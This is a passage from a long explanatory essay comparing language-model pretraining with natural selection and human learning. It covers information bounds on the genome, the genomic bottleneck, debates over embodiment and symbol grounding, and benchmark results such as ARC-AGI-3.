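Here wⱼ is one weight and η sets the step size. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, A, B and C, and the text continues with C. The network computes these probabilities from a score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token was the right one, so the slopes are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. If the training program could adjust the scores directly, with η = 1, the probabilities would become about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. In practice, the program works backwards from the scores through the network to find a slope for every weight.

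One version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights, so each training step used 70 billion slopes. Someone who could measure only the loss would have to rerun the whole batch of text 70 billion times, nudging one weight each time, to get the same information for a single step.

Pretraining also gives a model more guidance than the reinforcement learning that Grzankowski and colleagues compare with selection. If a model had to learn by trying out tokens and gave C a probability of 0.1, it would try C only about one time in ten. Pretraining is supervised learning, so the text supplies C every time. Reinforcement learning in post-training is closer to selection, though developers usually still change the weights by gradient descent.

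### Whether selection has an objective

The loss is an explicit formula that stays the same throughout training. Biologists have often pictured selection similarly, as pushing a population uphill on a landscape where height stands for average fitness, an image the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a book chapter, points out that populations climb only under particular conditions, and even then not usually by the steepest route.

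Average relative fitness can't rise, because relative fitness is each variant's offspring count divided by the mean. In the example above, the three relative fitnesses are 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5, and their average, weighted by the variants' shares, is 1, as it will be in every later generation. Selection therefore has no measure that improves as the loss does during training. The average number of offspring could serve as one, but selection can also lower it.

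In a hypothetical wood, tall trees shade their neighbours. If q is the share of tall trees, a short tree leaves 3 − 2q surviving seedlings and a tall one leaves 3.5 − 2q. A tall tree always leaves half a seedling more than a short one, so tallness spreads until every tree is tall. As it spreads, the average falls from 3 surviving seedlings per tree to 1.5, because every tree now puts energy into a long trunk and stands in its neighbours' shade.

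Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes several claims that people conflate when they say selection maximizes fitness. One is that selection reliably raises a population's average fitness. This holds in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each variant is. It fails once fitness depends on what others are doing, and it can also fail without that dependence. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness fell under selection alone. This can happen because a gene that helps a parent may harm offspring that inherit it in a different combination.

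Another claim is that a population settles only where its average fitness is at a peak. Birch cites models in which it settles at a minimum. A third claim is that each individual ends up with the best available option given what the others do. The tall trees satisfy this claim, since a short tree among them would do even worse. Sickle-cell anaemia is a counterexample. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease. Where malaria is common, both versions of the gene therefore persist, and some people are always born with a poor combination. A defender can reply that such a state lasts only until a mutation gets round the problem. Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a universal principle of maximization. He would rather show, for a particular trait, that the conditions for maximization held when it evolved.

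Grafen defends a more favourable view in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. R. A. Fisher's theorem, published in 1930, concerns the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies. Suppose a tenth of the trees in the wood are tall and average fitness is 2.85. One generation of selection raises the tall share to about 11.6%. Average fitness would rise to 2.86 if the shade stayed the same, but the extra shade lowers it to 2.83. Grafen thinks Fisher's theorem captures a sound intuition about the change with shade held constant. Birch accepts that the theorem is exactly true on its modern reading, but argues that it doesn't establish a biologically significant kind of maximization.

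The evolution reply doesn't require selection to maximize fitness. It needs only the premise that variants spread because their carriers reproduced more, which Birch doesn't dispute. If selection can even lower a population's average fitness, its success in producing minds is more surprising, and the simplicity of an objective looks even less important. But the comparison between fitness and the loss is now weaker in one respect, because the trees' target moved as the other trees changed, whereas a network's training text stays fixed, like the frozen parasites in the experiments by Zaman and his colleagues.

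### How much information selection can add

Evolution had far more time than any training run, and a sceptic may suspect that its results depended on that extra time. To compare the two, we need to know how much each can change in one step.

Geneticists measure the information that selection has put into a genome by how unlikely the result would be by chance. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence would match ten specified letters about once in a million (4¹⁰) tries. That corresponds to 20 bits, or two per letter. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it could hold at most 6 billion bits. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) expect that it holds far less, because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

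Selection adds information by letting some organisms reproduce more than others, so early estimates tied the rate to the number of deaths or lost offspring. Suppose each pair of animals has 16 young and two survive. If genes alone determined which two, selection would keep one animal in eight, adding log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation. A page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, uses this example to explain a bound from the physicist Robert Worden, and applies the 3 bits to the whole species, not to each couple. Luck plays a large part in most deaths in nature, so the realistic figure is lower. Worden's 2022 postscript to his 1995 paper, both titled *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, repeats his original estimate of "a small fraction of a bit per generation" for any one part of an organism.

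Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had reached a similar figure by a different method. He estimated that a population's loss of fitness while better genes replace worse ones is 0.199 per generation. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, this would add up to about 1.4 × 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, in line with his estimate of the order of 10⁸.

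Later work raised the limit a great deal. In a chapter called "Why have sex?", David MacKay calculated that sexual reproduction allows roughly √G bits per generation for a genome of G bits, or about 77,000 for 6 billion bits, as long as the genes contribute to fitness independently. Sex allows this much because one death can remove many slightly harmful genes at once, and reshuffling then brings the better ones together. Hledík and his co-authors proved a more general bound, which depends on the population size and on how much fitness varies. With an effective population of 10,000, two parents for each offspring and a modest variation in fitness, the bound is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

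These figures have very different implications for human evolution. If humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago and a generation lasts 20 years, selection has acted on our lineage for 300,000 generations.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes |
| One survivor in eight | 3 | 900,000 bits, or 110 kilobytes |
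| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 180 million bits, or 22 megabytes |
| MacKay | 77,000 | More than the genome can hold |

MacKay's rate assumes ideal conditions and couldn't have lasted. Hledík and colleagues also think their own example is unlikely over long periods. Evolution can approach their bound only when selection on each gene is weak, and some selection in our history was probably strong. Changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains. So selection probably added no more information to the genetic changes that separate us from chimpanzees than a few photographs contain.

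The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar calculation for a language model in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it can store 1.12 × 10¹² bits (140 gigabytes), or about 0.07 bits per token. The human genome would fit into 0.75 gigabytes. If each batch held 10 million tokens, training took 1.5 million steps, and the network stored up to 750,000 bits per step, 1,250 times the 600 bits in the table. Both storage figures are upper limits, since neither a genome nor a network uses all its capacity, but even a hundredfold overestimate wouldn't close the gap.

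Comparing the number of generations with the number of training steps is misleading, because a step can change much more than a generation can. A training run may have a few times as many steps as our lineage has had generations since it split from that of chimpanzees.

A person also evidently has access to far more information through experience than selection added to the genome in six million years, though nobody knows how much of it the brain keeps. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of only about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather about a billion. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds by the age of 20. Even at 10 bits per second, this makes 4.2 billion bits, 23 times the most generous realistic total in the table.

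### The genomic bottleneck

A human brain contains much more detail than the genome that builds it, a mismatch the neuroscientist Anthony Zador named the genomic bottleneck in 2019. Some simpler animals don't have this mismatch. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which has 302² ≈ 91,000 entries, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human cortex has around 10 billion neurons, and listing its connections might take 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times more than the roughly 10⁹ bits the human genome can hold.

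The genome must therefore specify rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes a few words and can lay out a grid of any size. Yet animals are born with specific skills. Spiders can spin webs soon after birth, and rats fear the smell of foxes without having met one. It isn't obvious that short rules could produce a network with such specific skills.

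*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) used a small artificial neural network as the "genome" of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the improved connections, and built a new large network from it. For recognizing handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

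The large network had about 636,000 parameters and its genome about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. Before any training of its own, the large network recognized 94% of new digits. An ordinary network starts at 10%, which is chance, and reaches 98% after full training. Even when the genome was more than 1,000 times smaller than the network, the starting score was 79%. On colour photographs of subjects such as cats and aeroplanes, the starting score was 76% with a 92-fold compression, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

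The team had hoped that squeezing a network through a bottleneck would also make it more general, but the evidence was mixed. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers of the photograph network to a network for reading house numbers, the network learned faster with compressed layers than with exact copies. The clearest benefit came with a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards. With ordinary training, it often learned to move in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. Cheetahs built from a compressed genome ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these cheetahs adapted much sooner than exact copies of a fully trained network, which first had to unlearn their odd movements.

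The experiments show that short rules can specify a capable network, but not how natural selection would find such rules. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent to optimize both the network and its genome. They also let what one generation learned shape the genome of the next, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Compression by a factor of a few hundred is also far less than the factor of about a million that a human brain needs. Learning has to supply much of the remaining detail.

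Pretraining also has a bottleneck, but it lies between the training text and the network's weights. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens make 60 terabytes of text, more than 400 times the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3's weights. The weights can't store all of that text, which favors learning general patterns. They can still store many particular facts, far more than a genome could, and they aren't compressed again before the network is used.

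### Which process pretraining resembles

Evolution built a learner, which then acquired most of what it knows. The evolution reply usually compares pretraining to evolution, but Scott Alexander thinks pretraining is more like the learning that came afterward, and calls his own use of evolution "slightly off". One reason he gives in his Astral Codex Ten post is that the genome is too small to contain the vocabulary of your native language or your mother's face. Even skills that might have fitted, such as walking, weren't worth the space. Evolution supplied ways to learn all of these instead.

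Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares pretraining to evolution but considers it a crude substitute, calling it "crappy evolution" in the interview with Patel. He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which evolution has equipped to run after its mother within minutes. Nobody knows how to run such a process for AI, he says, so developers train models to imitate documents from the Internet, which gives them a starting point with some knowledge and intelligence built in. He describes the resulting models as ghosts or spirits rather than animals because they come from imitating people, not from evolving in a world.

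Patel objects that evolution "gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge", whereas pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. The genome is too small to hold the strength of every connection in a brain, while a network's weights are the strengths of its own connections. Patel is right about most of what people know, but animals do inherit some skills. A zebra, for example, doesn't have to learn to run.

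Karpathy says that during pretraining a network picks up facts and, separately, develops general procedures, including in-context learning. He suspects that networks rely too much on the facts and therefore do badly in situations unlike anything on the Internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. If that core is possible, it would be the part of a language model that most resembles what evolution gave us.

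Patel suggests a numerical reason why in-context learning seems more intelligent than pretraining. While reading its input, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, about 35 million times the 0.07 bits per token that its weights can hold from training. This comparison overstates what the network learns from its input, because a token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits. The rest of the 320 kilobytes holds the network's processing of that token, which draws on earlier tokens and on knowledge already in the weights. The figures still fit Karpathy's description of the weights as a "hazy recollection" and the input as working memory.

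In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, places pretraining between evolution and human learning. Pretraining looks unlike human learning because networks need trillions of words and people don't. Amodei's explanation is that a brain begins life with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a network begins with random weights. Pretraining therefore has to do some of the work of evolution and some of the work of childhood learning. He also places reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning, and puts in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, it is a mistake to look for an exact match between the stages of training and the stages of human learning.

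Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, compares the genome to the training code, which fixes a network's layout and how it learns. He compares the connections in a brain to the network's weights, since both store what the system has learned. Evolution changed the genome, and each brain had to learn from scratch, whereas gradient descent changes the weights directly.

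The examples of the celibate monk and the cheeseburger treat people as products of ancient training who now live in a new environment. Pope replies that a modern person is a new learner with much the same genome, rather than a system that trained in the ancestral world and then moved. That person trained from birth in the modern world, where eating rich food was rewarding from the start. In his view, we can therefore learn little from the cheeseburger example about how one trained network will behave when its circumstances change. The example can still illustrate the more modest point that a process may select for one thing and produce creatures that care about another.

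Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, assuming two per second, while evolution makes one. In most animals, everything learned is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers, by contrast, don't train a network for billions of steps, then delete it and keep only a slight adjustment to the training code.

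However, AI development does have something like an outer process. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) describe a "dual optimization" in which gradient descent improves each model, while laboratories compare models on standard tests, build on the best and drop the rest. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that laboratories have tried millions of language models. Test results correspond to fitness, and design changes, such as the move to transformers, correspond to mutations, although engineers choose them deliberately.

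Chemla and Nefdt use this to criticize arguments about how children acquire language. If a randomly chosen learner picked up grammar from text, that would suggest grammar is easy to learn without special preparation. But today's networks aren't randomly chosen, because laboratories kept the designs that were good with language. The same point applies to the evolution reply. Next-token prediction may be the only objective in pretraining, but people also selected designs that were good at answering questions and solving problems.

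By the geneticists' measure, this selection needn't have supplied much information. Picking the best of a million random designs yields about 20 bits, as much as ten letters of DNA. The laboratories contribute more than that, since engineers build on earlier designs and partly understand what they are doing, but their contribution is still small compared with the weights. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a simple language model, whereas Llama 3's weights take up 140 gigabytes. Biology has a similar imbalance between a short genome and a vast number of brain connections. This similarity is a good reason to agree with Alexander and Pope about where pretraining belongs.

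| View | What pretraining most resembles | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | Evolution | Random variation and prediction error, with no agent acting for rewards |
| Karpathy | A crude version of evolution | It builds in abilities before further learning |
| Amodei | Something between evolution and a person's learning | Networks start from random weights |
| Astral Codex Ten | The brain's predictive learning | Both adjust connections to predict the next input |
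| Pope | Learning within a lifetime | Weights, like a brain's connections, store what the system has learned |
| Chemla and Nefdt | Learning, inside a larger process of selection | Laboratories choose among models |

If pretraining resembles learning within a lifetime, humans still show that a process with a simple objective can lead to understanding, since that argument doesn't require pretraining to match evolution exactly. But the stronger claim, that prediction training could produce understanding by itself, becomes harder to defend because human learning takes place in a brain that evolution prepared for it. A defender of this claim has to argue that a suitable design and an enormous amount of text can replace that preparation, as Amodei's account suggests they might.

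### Differences of speed and differences of outcome

Evolution has no gradient to follow, which mainly makes it slower. Mutations occur whether or not they will help, and selection succeeded because it acted on huge numbers of organisms over hundreds of millions of years. Each step of gradient descent is better guided. Neither process easily finds a skill that needs many changes at once when none of them helps alone. Digital organisms rewarded only for the hardest function had this problem, as did networks that had to find paths through star-shaped graphs. So evolution's taking much longer is not evidence that it could produce things that training can't.

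A more important difference is when each process scores performance. Selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves over its whole life, so a wrong turn can affect everything that follows. Teacher forcing gives a network the correct previous tokens at every step, which is why the networks in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment could do well in training without learning to plan. A score for the whole outcome gives little information about where things went wrong, but it can't be improved by a shortcut that works only when the hard choice has already been made. Reinforcement learning that rewards a finished answer is more like selection in this respect.

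Selection can also change how an animal learns, while gradient descent leaves the network's layout and training rule unchanged. Training can still produce a method of learning within that fixed design, as research on in-context learning shows. Karpathy describes a study in which a network received pairs of numbers that lay on a line and had to continue the pattern. Its weights turned out to contain something resembling a small gradient-descent procedure, which the network ran on its input. He says nobody knows whether large language models do the same.

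Storage capacity may have the greatest effect on what each process produces. A genome is too small to hold the answers to most problems an animal will meet, so evolution could provide for them only through general rules and an ability to learn. A network's weights can hold an enormous number of answers, and gradient descent will store them wherever that lowers the loss. A language model could therefore store far more knowledge than any animal while understanding less of it. A correct answer to a familiar question is poor evidence of whether the model understands, because the network may have stored the answer. An animal that solves a problem new to its species can't have inherited the solution, and the fairest comparison for a language model is a problem whose solution isn't in its training text.

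## Whether understanding needs a body, action and something at stake

A squirrel that misjudges the gap between two branches falls. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection tested nervous systems by what happened to animals when they acted. A network in pretraining only predicts text, and a wrong prediction has no consequence for it except a small change to its weights. If understanding arose because animals had to act and live with the results, then the human case doesn't show that prediction could produce it too. The middle version of the evolution reply would then fail at its fourth premise, that understanding requires nothing that evolution had and prediction training lacks.

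There is a statistical reason to think that acting teaches more than watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm comes on 20% of all days but on 80% of the days when a barometer's needle is low. Records of the needle and the weather can't settle whether the low needle brings the storm. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand can find out, because storms still come on only 20% of those days:

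P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2

Here "do" means somebody set the needle rather than just reading it. Young animals constantly run similar experiments by pushing, biting and dropping things.

A reader can learn from other people's experiments. A good barometer manual, for example, explains that air pressure moves the needle. But someone must first do the experiment and write about it, and people seldom write down what everyone learns by handling things. Reading also corrects mistakes less reliably than acting in the world does. A false belief about medicine can survive in books for centuries, while an animal that misjudges which branches will hold its weight is likely to die in a fall.

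### Sutton on mimicking people

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a similar argument in a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He says that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, without acquiring one themselves. In his view, a world model would let them predict what will happen, but they can only predict "what a person would say".

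Sutton also thinks the models lack any ground truth. An agent can predict the result of its action, see what happens and correct itself. A chatbot, in his view, never learns whether what it said was the right thing to say, because nothing in its training defines what that would be. He regards having goals as the essence of intelligence, and he denies that next-token prediction is a goal, because it "doesn't change the world". He would rather start from animals, and says that if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

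Sutton objects to what language models predict, not to learning by prediction. His ideal agent has a policy for choosing actions, an estimate of how well things are going, a way of working out its current situation from its senses, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. The agent learns the transition model by acting and seeing what happens, and reward supplies only a small part of the information.

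What a person would say and what will happen differ less sharply than he suggests. In Yudkowsky's example of the scientist's report, predicting the text can require predicting an experiment's result. But a network can't choose which experiment comes next, and if nobody ran the experiment that would settle a question, it has to do without that result.

Sutton's argument about goals is weaker when used against the evolution analogy. Organisms needn't have fitness as a goal either, as the celibate monk shows, so a system could be intelligent even if its training target isn't its own goal. Sutton could answer that a squirrel does have goals, such as getting nuts, and that a base model has no obvious equivalent. That is a fair point about base models, but whether prediction training can produce goals, as selection did, is an open question. Having something at stake also isn't enough for understanding,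 since bacteria act on their surroundings and die of their mistakes.

### What a body might contribute

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could come to mean anything. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't know finds only more words they don't know. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) summarizes Harnad's answer as the view that symbols need a causal connection to the environment through the senses, so "red" has to be grounded in seeing red. In the more recent *Language writ large*, Harnad says that language models completely lack this grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent coherence comes from constraints inherent in human language at large scale.

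Cognitive scientists have developed a related account of human concepts, called grounded cognition. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, it began in opposition to the view that concepts are abstract symbols, like words in a language of thought. Its supporters hold that concepts get their meaning from their links to perception and action. They have proposed that these links depend partly on the situation (such as which way someone's head is facing), the person's body (such as whether they are left-handed) and regularities in the environment (such as the downward pull of gravity).

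Arguments like these can give the body any of three jobs.

| What the body supplies | Example | What it would mean for the evolution analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lifting a stone shows how heavy it is | A network trained on text has gaps, which other data might fill |
| Selection pressure | An animal that misjudges a gap falls | Prediction may favour different internal states from those that survival favoured |
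| Part of the meaning | A thought is about water because of the thinker's contact with water | A network without that contact can't understand, however well it performs |

If the body matters only as a source of information, the analogy holds with some exceptions, which researchers can look for. If it matters because of selection pressure, the analogy fits pretraining badly but may fit a model trained by acting and being scored on the results. Neither case would make a biological body necessary, because cameras can supply information and a simulated world can supply consequences.

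If contact with the world is part of what gives a thought its meaning, good performance can't settle whether a model understands. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing a text-only model's concepts with those of a model that also has sensory data. It argues that if researchers find no measurable difference, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to whether language models are good models of the human mind. That is a reasonable test of whether the senses supply information that text lacks. But someone who thinks contact with water is part of the meaning of "water" could accept that the two models are measurably identical and still say that only one has thoughts about water.

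### Thinking without senses

Chalmers argues that thinking doesn't require having senses, now or in the past. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. The closest historical example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his vision blocked and his limbs held apart so that they can't feel each other. Avicenna says the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers notes that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using.

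A pure thinker could begin with arithmetic, from simple sums to a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers thinks it could also have thoughts about itself, about causes, and about whether something outside it was producing its thoughts. Such a being seems conceivable, so he takes it to be possible unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons, including the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or representation. He finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

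A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp what red, painful or loud mean, or what it is to walk or dance. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because it would have no connection with him. If a being also exchanged text with people, the name "Obama" would reach it through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to the man himself, which is how the name reaches most people who use it. Chalmers concludes that a linguistic community can supply the causal connection that makes a word refer to something, though this being still wouldn't fully understand "red".

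A critic may object that people who have never met Obama have met other people, so they can attach his name to concepts they acquired first-hand, while a language model would have to inherit all its connections to the world at once. Chalmers's pure thinker suggests a reply. Concepts such as cause, part and number don't seem to need senses, so the model could start with them. Anyone who thinks, like Harnad, that all meaning has to rest on the senses will reject that starting point.

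Even if Chalmers is right that a mind could exist without senses, his argument doesn't show that training would produce one. He thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. People may therefore need senses to develop a mind, even though other thinkers could exist without them. Similarly, a text-only mind could be possible even if next-token prediction can't produce one. Chalmers says explicitly that he is answering one objection to the idea that language models think, not arguing that they do.

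### What language carries about the senses

People born with little or no sight provide some evidence of what words can teach about a missing sense. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite studies in which such people represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people did. Xu and her colleagues caution that this is hard to interpret, because touch and internal sensations are correlated with visual knowledge and may fill some of the gaps. Blind people also move about, act and get hurt, so their knowledge of colour shows that language can make up for much of what one sense would have supplied, but not that it can replace a whole body.

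Xu and her colleagues extended the test to language models. They gave four models much the same instructions as people who had rated about 4,442 words in two surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500. The ratings covered 18 features. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso. The other seven, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, did not ask directly about the senses or movement.

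The researchers then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well individual people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) lists which of the models had trained on images.

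| Model | Training data | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst where bodily experience should matter most, as one would expect if text lacks some of the information that bodies supply. Training on images seems to have helped. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5's ratings of how easy words are to imagine had a correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4's. The improvement was generally largest for the features most closely related to vision. But OpenAI had disclosed little about how the two models differed, so images may not explain all of the improvement, and Gemini,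 which was also trained on images, did not match people on any of the sensory features.

It's also unclear whether the low scores reflect missing knowledge. How much people experience a flower through their torso is a fact about people, and a model could learn it without a torso. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings and tested it on English words. They measured how closely the model and people agreed on which pairs of words are similar, such as "pasta" and "noodles". The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised it to 0.577 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

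This training gave the model no new senses, only numbers that people had written down. The result suggests that much of the gap came from lacking information, or from failing to use information the model already had. There is some evidence for the second explanation. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of a concept, and found that 21 language models differed from people in how they grounded abstract concepts. But it also found features inside several of Google's Gemma models that related to the senses, internal states and social life. Some of the gain from Wu and colleagues' training may have been skill at producing ratings, since a version trained on questions and answers instead of direct ratings improved much less on the rating task.

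Chalmers cites more evidence that text contains a lot of sensory information. Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues found that a model trained on text about colours or directions arranged them in nearly the same way as a model that had also trained on images. The version of GPT-4 trained with images did about as well as the text-only version on exams such as law school tests. Images therefore seem to add surprisingly little to knowledge that people can put into words.

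### Seeing and reading the results of actions

Models have trouble with things that people take in at a glance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

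Kelly and her colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and they preferred failures that people would find shocking. The 73% therefore isn't an estimate of how models' errors are distributed in general, but it does show that weaknesses in perception can persist in models that can prove difficult theorems.

Training on images hasn't removed these weaknesses, possibly because human sight involves action. A person counting sheep moves their eyes from one to the next and looks back when they lose track. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests this kind of repeated looking. The best of six models solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since those July 2026 results.

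*TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested newer models on puzzles that required clicking and dragging objects in a three-dimensional scene. The models moved objects accurately, but perception errors caused 57.1% of their failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. Even on tasks where the models could check the effect of each move, 48 of 63 failures came from misperception. This matters for the argument about selection pressure because a system can't learn from the consequences of its actions if it misreads them.

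People misread scenes too, despite having bodies. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. Most human errors came from failing to update the scene after something had moved, though one might expect a lifetime of moving around to teach people to do this.

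### Learning from consequences in ARC-AGI-3

In the interview, Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem can notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton replied that language models don't really predict what will happen, so nothing surprises them and they don't change when something unexpected occurs. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned.

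A benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests and competitions, comes close to testing this claim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of new games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, players can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players have to experiment to work out the rules, and then plan. The designers checked that a million random steps wouldn't get anyone past the levels after the opening tutorial. Players score lower the more actions they need, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

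People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored less than 1%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. By September, the results no longer fitted Sutton's claim. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November.

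ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of these models, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. About 500 members of the public had tried the games in tests before the launch. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. The model kept compact notes on the objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned to make. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to model the guards' patrols in a maze game, and another to check its predictions against what it saw.

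This is a transition model in Sutton's sense, because it predicts what actions will lead to, and the model built it by acting. But building one is easier in ARC-AGI-3 than in the real world. The games change only when the player moves, their rules are deterministic, and the designers deliberately kept perception simple. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering although the prompt didn't include it.

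The results are also weak evidence of what prediction alone can teach, because all the high-scoring models had been through post-training. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that as of March 2026, base models that answer without long reasoning still did poorly on the foundation's first benchmark, even though its puzzles require no exploration. This pattern fits the view that consequences matter and suggests that a network can learn from them without a body. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice with checkable outcomes in post-training and how much came from having time to reason.

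Playing the games didn't change the models' weights either. Everything GPT-6 Astra learned about a game was in its input, its notes and its working memory. The model's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which preserves only the notes a model chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

Sutton thinks learning should go into the weights, because the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee spends months finding out what particular clients like and how the company works. A model that keeps all this in its input will eventually run out of room, and it loses the information when a new conversation starts unless someone has saved the notes. That seriously limits a system meant to learn on the job, but it doesn't show that the system failed to understand the game while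 playing. Someone with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and forget it within minutes, and we don't conclude that they never understood it. Sutton could answer, as Dennett did about Brother John, that such a person learned to converse before the illness, through years of acting and talking. A language model's earlier learning came from text and images, and from whatever practice its developers gave it afterwards.

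## What networks trained to predict come to represent

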